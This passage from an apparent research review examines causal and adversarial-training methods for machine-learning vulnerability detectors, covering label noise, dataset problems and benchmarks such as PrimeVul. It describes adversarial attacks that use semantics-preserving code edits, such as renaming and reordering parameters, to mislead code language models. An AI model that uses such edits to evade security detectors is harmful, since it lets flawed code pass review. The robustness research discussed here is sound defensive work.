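Adversarial training shows most clearly where a causal account makes a practical difference. Like augmentation, it trains on edited functions, but it searches for edits that mislead the current model. *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022) took this general approach with a framework called CARROT, which includes an attack that uses optimisation to find such edits. If T(x) is the set of permitted edits of x, the two objectives are

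```text
Random augmentation:   minimise the average of ℓ(x', y) over random x' in T(x)
Adversarial training:  minimise the largest ℓ(x', y) over all x' in T(x)
```

Random augmentation makes names independent of the label, as they would be in a randomized experiment. In adversarial training, names depend on the label because the attack picks ones that push the model toward the wrong answer. If a model associates `myvar` with vulnerable code, the attack will put `myvar` into safe functions. The correlation in the training data can then reverse, and the attack has to keep changing its choices as the model learns. Adversarial training is therefore a poor way to estimate the effect of an intervention. It may still be the better choice for someone who expects an attacker, since it prepares the model for the worst case.

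*GenCode* (2024), which falls between the two, generates many edited functions and trains on those with the highest error. This improved accuracy more than choosing functions at random or choosing those with the lowest error. However, selecting functions by gradients, which measure how the error responds to small changes, produced more robust models. The method that gives the best ordinary accuracy is therefore not necessarily the best at resisting misleading edits, which is a reason to be careful with Snopy's results.

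Adversarial training also tends to protect best against the attack that supplied the examples. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026), three models averaged 68.62% on vulnerability detection under an attack called Strike after fine-tuning on Strike examples, but 55.36% after fine-tuning on examples from another attack, CODA. Causal augmentation could have the same weakness, since it relies on a chosen set of edits.

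A training method can also be given a causal explanation after the fact. *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Causality*, which is about neural networks in general, draws a causal graph of how adversarial examples arise and concludes that models are vulnerable because they focus on spurious correlations. If that is right, ordinary adversarial training already reduces reliance on spurious features, even when it isn't described that way. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026), for example, fine-tunes models on inputs with altered characters, words and sentences, and presents this as training for robustness.

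The causal account is most useful for choosing the edits. It implies that new names should be independent of the label, that both classes should be edited in the same way, and that edits should not change the causes of the label. But once the edits are fixed, training on "intervention examples" is the same computation as training on augmented data. Any further benefit must come from an additional loss term, such as the invariance penalty.

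Few published comparisons test for that benefit. Rahman and colleagues compared CausalVul only with baseline models, none of them trained on augmented data. Snopy, a causal method, was compared with SVulD, which uses contrastive learning, but the two also differ in their encoders and training data, and the test included no perturbed code. CausalCode's claim to outperform other robustness methods is the most relevant of the three. The most informative experiment would train the same encoder on the same edited functions with and without the invariance penalty, and compare both with an adversarially trained version limited to the same kinds of edit.

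## Whether the gains carry over to new data, new perturbations and larger models

Training on altered code is most useful if it also protects a detector against changes its designers did not anticipate. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme tested whether ordinary data augmentation does this. They wrote ten semantics-preserving edits, such as renaming a function's parameters, reordering them and inserting comments, plus an eleventh that picks one of the ten at random for each function. For each of six detectors, they applied one edit to the training functions and either the same edit or a different one to the test functions.

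The table gives accuracy on Devign, averaged over the edits. The last three columns show the change in percentage points relative to the unedited test code.

| Detector | Unedited test code | Edited test code, ordinary training | Training on the same edit | Training on a different edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 65.1% | −3.4 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | −1.5 | −0.6 | −2.1 |
| UniXcoder | 69.3% | −4.3 | −1.1 | −5.0 |
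| Average of all six | 65.7% | −2.5 | −0.7 | −3.2 |

Training on the edit used in testing recovered most of the lost performance, but after training on a different edit, all six detectors did slightly worse than with no augmentation. On a second dataset, VulDeePecker, the average loss in F1 grew from 0.043 without augmentation to 0.059 with mismatched training. Risse and Böhme report the best test score over ten rounds of training, which makes every score a little too high but cannot explain why mismatched training fails.

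Training on a random mix of the other edits recovered part of the lost performance. Some of the edits are similar (several insert comments, for example), so the mix usually contained one close to the test edit. The result suggests that variety helps, but it doesn't show that a detector can learn to ignore surface features in general.

Renaming the parameters or the function lowered accuracy by about one point or less, so names were not the main weakness either. Changing the order of the parameters lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the detector, and adding an extra function and a call to it lowered it by 1.8 to 18.1 points.

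Risse and Böhme point out that Rahman and colleagues never tested CausalVul on kinds of edit it was not designed to handle. CausalVul's causal graph gives little reason to expect protection against reordered parameters, because adjusting for names and API calls does not block a path through parameter order. Some protection is possible, since the vector M may also carry information about order. Testing this would only require running the trained detectors on functions with reordered parameters.

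### What wrong labels do to the scores

Several groups have checked by hand whether functions labelled vulnerable are in fact vulnerable, and their results for Devign differ widely. Risse and Böhme confirmed 68 of 100 labels, rejected 23 and could not decide on nine. In a later sample of 100, Risse, Liu and Böhme, in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, confirmed 47. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, confirmed 24% of a sample of 50. The results differ partly because the groups defined vulnerability differently. Ding and colleagues, for example, did not count a function as vulnerable if the flaw was spread over several functions. For Big-Vul, Risse, Liu and Böhme confirmed 39% of labels, and Ding and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 25%.

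These percentages limit how well an F1 score can measure vulnerability detection. Suppose that every function labelled safe is safe, and that a detector flags exactly the functions that are vulnerable. Its precision is 1, because every function it flags is labelled vulnerable. But its recall equals the share of vulnerable labels that are correct, because it doesn't flag the functions wrongly labelled vulnerable.

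| Dataset | Vulnerable labels that are correct | F1 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 24% | 0.39 |
| Devign | 47% | 0.64 |
| Devign | 68% | 0.81 |
| Big-Vul | 25% | 0.40 |
| Big-Vul | 39% | 0.56 |

If some functions labelled safe also contain flaws, a perfect detector would score even lower. CausalVul's best result on Devign was 0.68. If the 47% figure is right, no detector could score that high by finding vulnerabilities alone, so part of the score must come from predicting which safe functions are mislabelled as vulnerable.

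Such labeling errors can be predictable. Of the wrong labels that Risse, Liu and Böhme found in Devign, 54% came from commits that did not fix a vulnerability, 38% from functions that developers had to change to fit a fix elsewhere, and 8% from unrelated changes such as tidying. All three sources of error depend on a project's commit habits, so the errors can correlate with the names in its code.

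Risse and Böhme expect comparisons between detectors to hold despite the label errors, even if the absolute scores are wrong. That is reasonable if the errors are unrelated to the features the detectors use. But a detector that stops using names may also stop reproducing label errors that correlate with names, so its F1 could fall even as it gets better at finding flaws. A rise in F1 could also come from fitting the errors better. When gains are as small as CausalVul's average of just under 0.02, we cannot tell from the labels of these two datasets whether a detector has become better at finding flaws or at fitting the errors.

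Functions copied between the training and test sets let a detector score better by recognising names, and they are mainly a problem in Big-Vul. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of Big-Vul's vulnerable test functions also appear in its training set, ignoring differences in spacing, compared with 0.6% in Devign.

### PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to avoid these problems. They merged Big-Vul with three similar collections, left out Devign because so many of its commits had nothing to do with security, and removed duplicates. They labelled a function vulnerable only under one of two conditions:

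1. It is the only function that a security fix changed.
2. The public description of the flaw mentions the function by name, or mentions its file and the fix changed no other function there.

In the dataset creators' own checks, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% of those from the second were correct. The dataset has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions from 755 projects. The oldest 80% of commits form the training set and the newest 10% form the test set, so a model never trains on commits newer than those it is tested on.

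The table gives F1 for two encoders from the CausalVul experiments and for StarCoder2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned all three in the ordinary way.

| Model | Trained and tested on Big-Vul | Trained on Big-Vul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| UniXcoder | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
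| Flagging everything | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Training on Big-Vul barely helped models detect vulnerabilities in PrimeVul. Only 2.7% of the PrimeVul test functions are vulnerable, which lowers F1 even for an equally good detector, but this explains only a small part of the drop in F1 from Big-Vul. CodeBERT would still score about 0.5 if its detection and false-alarm rates were the same as on Big-Vul. The rest of the drop could come from cleaner labels, newer code, fewer duplicates or the loss of clues such as Big-Vul's layout. These changed together, so the scores do not show how much each contributed.

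StarCoder2 has more than 50 times as many parameters as CodeBERT but did no better on PrimeVul. Even large gains on Big-Vul, where Rahman and colleagues measured theirs, may therefore not carry over to new data.

Ding and colleagues also tried to improve UniXcoder's training, and their results show that F1 can rise without better detection at a low false-positive rate. They added a contrastive objective that pushes apart the representations of functions with different labels. This raised F1 from 0.214 to 0.245, more than CausalVul's average gain. They then set the threshold so that the detector flagged at most 0.5% of safe functions, which is closer to what a developer would tolerate. At that limit, the detector missed 90.5% of vulnerabilities, slightly more than the 89.2% it missed without the new objective. Penalising errors on vulnerable functions more heavily also raised F1 but left about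 90% of vulnerabilities undetected. Measuring CausalVul this way would show whether its higher F1 comes with better detection.

### Telling a flaw from its fix

A function and its repaired version usually share almost all their names, so a correlation between names and labels cannot help a detector tell them apart. Such pairs therefore test whether a detector identifies the flaw itself. PrimeVul's test set has 564 pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text.

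For each pair, a detector can get both versions right, call both vulnerable, call both safe, or reverse them by flagging only the repaired one. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each outcome for detectors that Ding and colleagues tested. GPT-4 reasoned step by step before answering. The last row comes from *VulTriage* (2026), which describes a system that gives a large language model extra context about each function. That row covers 435 PrimeVul pairs, and three of its four figures follow from the reported detection and false-alarm rates.

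| Detector | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 1.8 | 11.4 | 86.2 | 0.7 |
| UniXcoder | 1.6 | 12.1 | 85.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 12.9 | 54.3 | 24.5 | 8.3 |
| Random guessing | 22.7 | 26.2 | 26.4 | 24.7 |
| VulTriage | 33.8 | 47.6 | 12.0 | 6.7 |

Subtracting the share of pairs reversed (last column) from the share entirely right (first column) gives a fairer measure than the first column alone, because the difference equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is about 1 point for CodeBERT, 5 for GPT-4 and 27 for VulTriage, and close to zero for random guessing. Guessing gets more pairs entirely right than the first three detectors do, but this overstates how bad they are, because a detector that calls nearly everything safe gets few pairs right and also reverses few.

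The GPT-4 figures date from 2024, and newer systems have improved unevenly. *VulInstruct* (2025), which teaches language models to reason from security specifications, reports 17.2% of pairs classified correctly and an F1 of 0.45. VulTriage scores higher on both measures, but its F1 of 0.69 is only just above the 0.67 that a detector would get on balanced pairs by flagging every function. Its weakness is that it wrongly flags 54% of the repaired functions.

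Training on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions helps only a little. Risse and Böhme paired every vulnerable function in Devign with its repaired version. After ordinary training, their six detectors averaged 43.4% accuracy on these pairs, and CodeBERT got only 29.4%. A detector that ignored the flaw would score about 50%, since half the functions are repaired versions. CodeBERT must have flagged the repaired versions more often than the originals, so some other difference between them misled it. After training on pairs, the average rose to 59.8%.

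That last figure is relevant to every method in this field. Training on pairs removes most of the correlation between names and labels without any causal formula, so the encoders have to learn from the repair, and they learned only a little from it. Some "repairs" fix nothing, and the resulting wrong labels make the task harder. Even so, removing misleading names does not by itself make an encoder of this size good at recognising flaws.

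*Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) independently reruns CausalVul on this kind of test. The paper proposes a detector called ReasonVul and evaluates it on 435 PrimeVul pairs. It also runs the public code of eight other learning-based detectors in the same environment, including CausalVul, Coca and LineVul. The rerun is valuable because it uses cleaner data and was done by people with no stake in CausalVul, but it is designed to rank whole systems against ReasonVul. LineVul, a fine-tuned CodeBERT, is the closest of these detectors to CausalVul without its causal step. A difference between the two could be attributed to that step only if they also shared the same encoder, preprocessing and training settings.

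### When the function does not contain the answer

A more basic limit is that, even with clean labels, a function's code may not contain enough information to identify its flaw. Risse, Liu and Böhme tested this on the 151 functions they had confirmed as vulnerable in samples from Devign, Big-Vul and DiverseVul. Two security researchers judged each function separately, agreed on 98% of them, and concluded that none of the 151 flaws could be identified from the function alone.

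One example divides a size by an argument called `num_splits`, which crashes the program if a caller passes zero but is safe if every caller checks first. The missing information was about the function's arguments, as in this example, in 40% to 47% of cases, depending on the dataset. In another 43% to 52%, it was about what another function does. The rest depended on type definitions, global settings or the system the program runs on.

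They also tried the reverse with 90 functions labelled safe. For 82 of them, they could invent a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable.

In causal terms, the label depends on the text x and on a context k that the detector never sees. If the context is independent of the text, even a perfect adjustment gives

P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_k P(Y | x, k) P(k)

This is an average over contexts. Suppose callers let a zero through in 30% of the programs that contain a function like the one above. The correct value is then 0.3 for every copy, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 will classify them all as safe. Adjusting for names can bring a biased estimate closer to 0.3, but it cannot identify which copies are in the dangerous 30%, because the input doesn't contain that information.

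This study uses a strict standard: certainty. A function that divides by an unchecked argument is riskier than one that checks, and a tool that ranks functions by risk could still save a reviewer time. Inventing a dangerous context for a safe function doesn't show that such contexts are common. Some of the missing information is also general knowledge, such as what a widely used library function does, which a model may have learned in pre-training. The finding rules out reliable yes-or-no answers for such functions, but a model could still give useful estimates of their risk.

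If the text determines almost none of the labels, a detector that gets most of them right on a benchmark must be using some correlate of the context or of the labelling process. Some of these correlates would be spurious on new code, but others, such as names that identify a project whose callers always check their arguments, remain valid as long as the detector is used on that project.

Both groups recommend giving detectors more context. Devign, Big-Vul and PrimeVul all record which commit a function came from, so researchers can recover the rest of the program. Some evidence suggests that additional information helps. *VulTriage* reports an ablation on 131 pairs in which the full system got 55 pairs right, compared with between 42 and 45 after removing any one of its three additions, which it calls control information, knowledge and explanation. A detector that also reads a function's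 callers will see many more names, so it would still need protection from misleading ones.

### Inside a larger model

Misleading names can affect larger models, as Shen and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini. Researchers can also examine such a model's internal computations to find out whether its judgment of a function depends on the flaw.

Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, did this for Gemma-2-2b, an open model with 2 billion parameters and 26 layers, using 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions from PrimeVul. They compared the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that control which tokens influence which, on functions it had classified correctly. Some heads focused more sharply on safe functions than on vulnerable ones. The paper calls these heads "safety detectors" and concludes that the model mostly relies on signs of safe code and classifies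 a function as vulnerable when it detects none.

They then switched off parts of the network. When they replaced layer 11's output with its average, accuracy on vulnerable functions fell from 100% to 6%. Switching off 20 selected neurons in layer 7 halved it. Because these are interventions, they establish that the model needs those parts to answer "vulnerable", but not what the parts respond to. Switching off a head could lower accuracy whether the head reacts to a missing length check or to names common in carefully written projects.

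Function length could also explain some of the results. Al Atiiq and colleagues report between 25,000 and 220,000 active units per layer for vulnerable functions, compared with 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. The model's hidden vectors have 2,304 entries per token, so these counts presumably add up over tokens and grow with the length of the function. They describe balancing the two classes but not matching them for length. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could rename variables, or add and remove a single check, and measure changes in the same attention heads.

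If the account is right, it fits the missing-context problem, because a model that looks for checks inside the function will raise a false alarm whenever the caller does the checking.

### Obstacles to backdoor adjustment in large language models

CausalVul's formula needs three things that are hard to get from a large language model:

1. Access to representations. CausalVul trains a small network on vectors from two layers of the encoder. A company that offers a model only through an online service usually doesn't expose those vectors.
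2. A fixed set of answers. The formula averages the probability of each label. A model that writes a paragraph about a possible flaw has no short list of answers to average over, although one can ask it for a final yes or no.
3. Known training data. CausalVul finds spurious names by counting them in labelled training functions. Nobody outside the company can count names in an undisclosed pre-training collection, or tell how often they occurred with descriptions of flaws.

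Researchers can avoid most of this by fine-tuning an open model themselves. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2 as a classifier, so its layers, labels and fine-tuning data were available, and in principle one could add CausalVul's second input. That would still leave correlations from pre-training unmeasured.

Renaming works even for a closed model. One can submit the same function many times with different random names and average the yes-or-no answers, which takes one full query per version. Imgrund and colleagues did something similar with smaller detectors.

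Gui and Ji (2025) apply a similar idea to text in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*. They treat the biases from pre-training as an unobserved confounder that links the events in a question, such as "husbands set the alarm", to the answer. GPT-4o-mini replaces each event with a placeholder, and a program assigns random capital letters to the placeholders. Gui and Ji fine-tune a smaller model on the converted questions, and convert new questions in the same way before the model answers them. They describe this as similar in spirit to backdoor adjustment. With only 100 training examples, models of about 3 billion parameters trained this way outperformed models with ordinary fine-tuning and some larger models on two sets of reasoning problems.

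For code, a parser could make the replacement more reliably than a language model. But Gui and Ji assume that a question's logical structure determines its answer, and the problems they used were designed to make this true. A function's structure often does not determine whether the function is vulnerable, and its names may be evidence about the missing context. Success on logic problems is therefore weak evidence that the method would work for vulnerability detection.

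Other researchers use the front-door criterion, which requires a mediator but no measurement of the confounder. In *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025) treat the model's written reasoning as the mediator between the question and the answer. They sample several lines of reasoning, group similar ones, and vary the background text that accompanies the question. They then choose the answer with the largest estimated causal effect instead of the most frequent one. Their method needs only the model's text output, and they tested it on questions that require outside knowledge. In *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) shorten the reasoning and choose between two versions of the front-door formula depending on the task. They tested their method on mathematics,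 common sense, multi-step questions and fact checking.

The criterion requires the question to affect the answer only through the written reasoning. Li and colleagues note that language models may select an answer first and then generate reasoning to justify it, which would violate this requirement.

The formula has a problem too. The usual front-door formula averages over other questions, and this step is what removes the hidden confounder. Both papers treat the question as fixed and drop that average, which leaves

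P(A | do(Q)) = Σ_c,e P(c | Q, e) P(A | c, Q, e) P(e) = Σ_e P(A | Q, e) P(e)

The second equality is ordinary probability, because summing over every line of reasoning returns the answer's probability given the question and the background text. This leaves a backdoor adjustment for the background text alone, so any correction for the model's internal bias has to come from how the researchers estimate the terms. Li and colleagues, for example, add worked examples of correct and incorrect reasoning to the prompt, which could improve answers without any causal explanation.

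In vulnerability detection, the fixed question would be the function, including its misleading names. Sampling more lines of reasoning would leave the name `myvar` in the function, so removing it would require renaming the variable.
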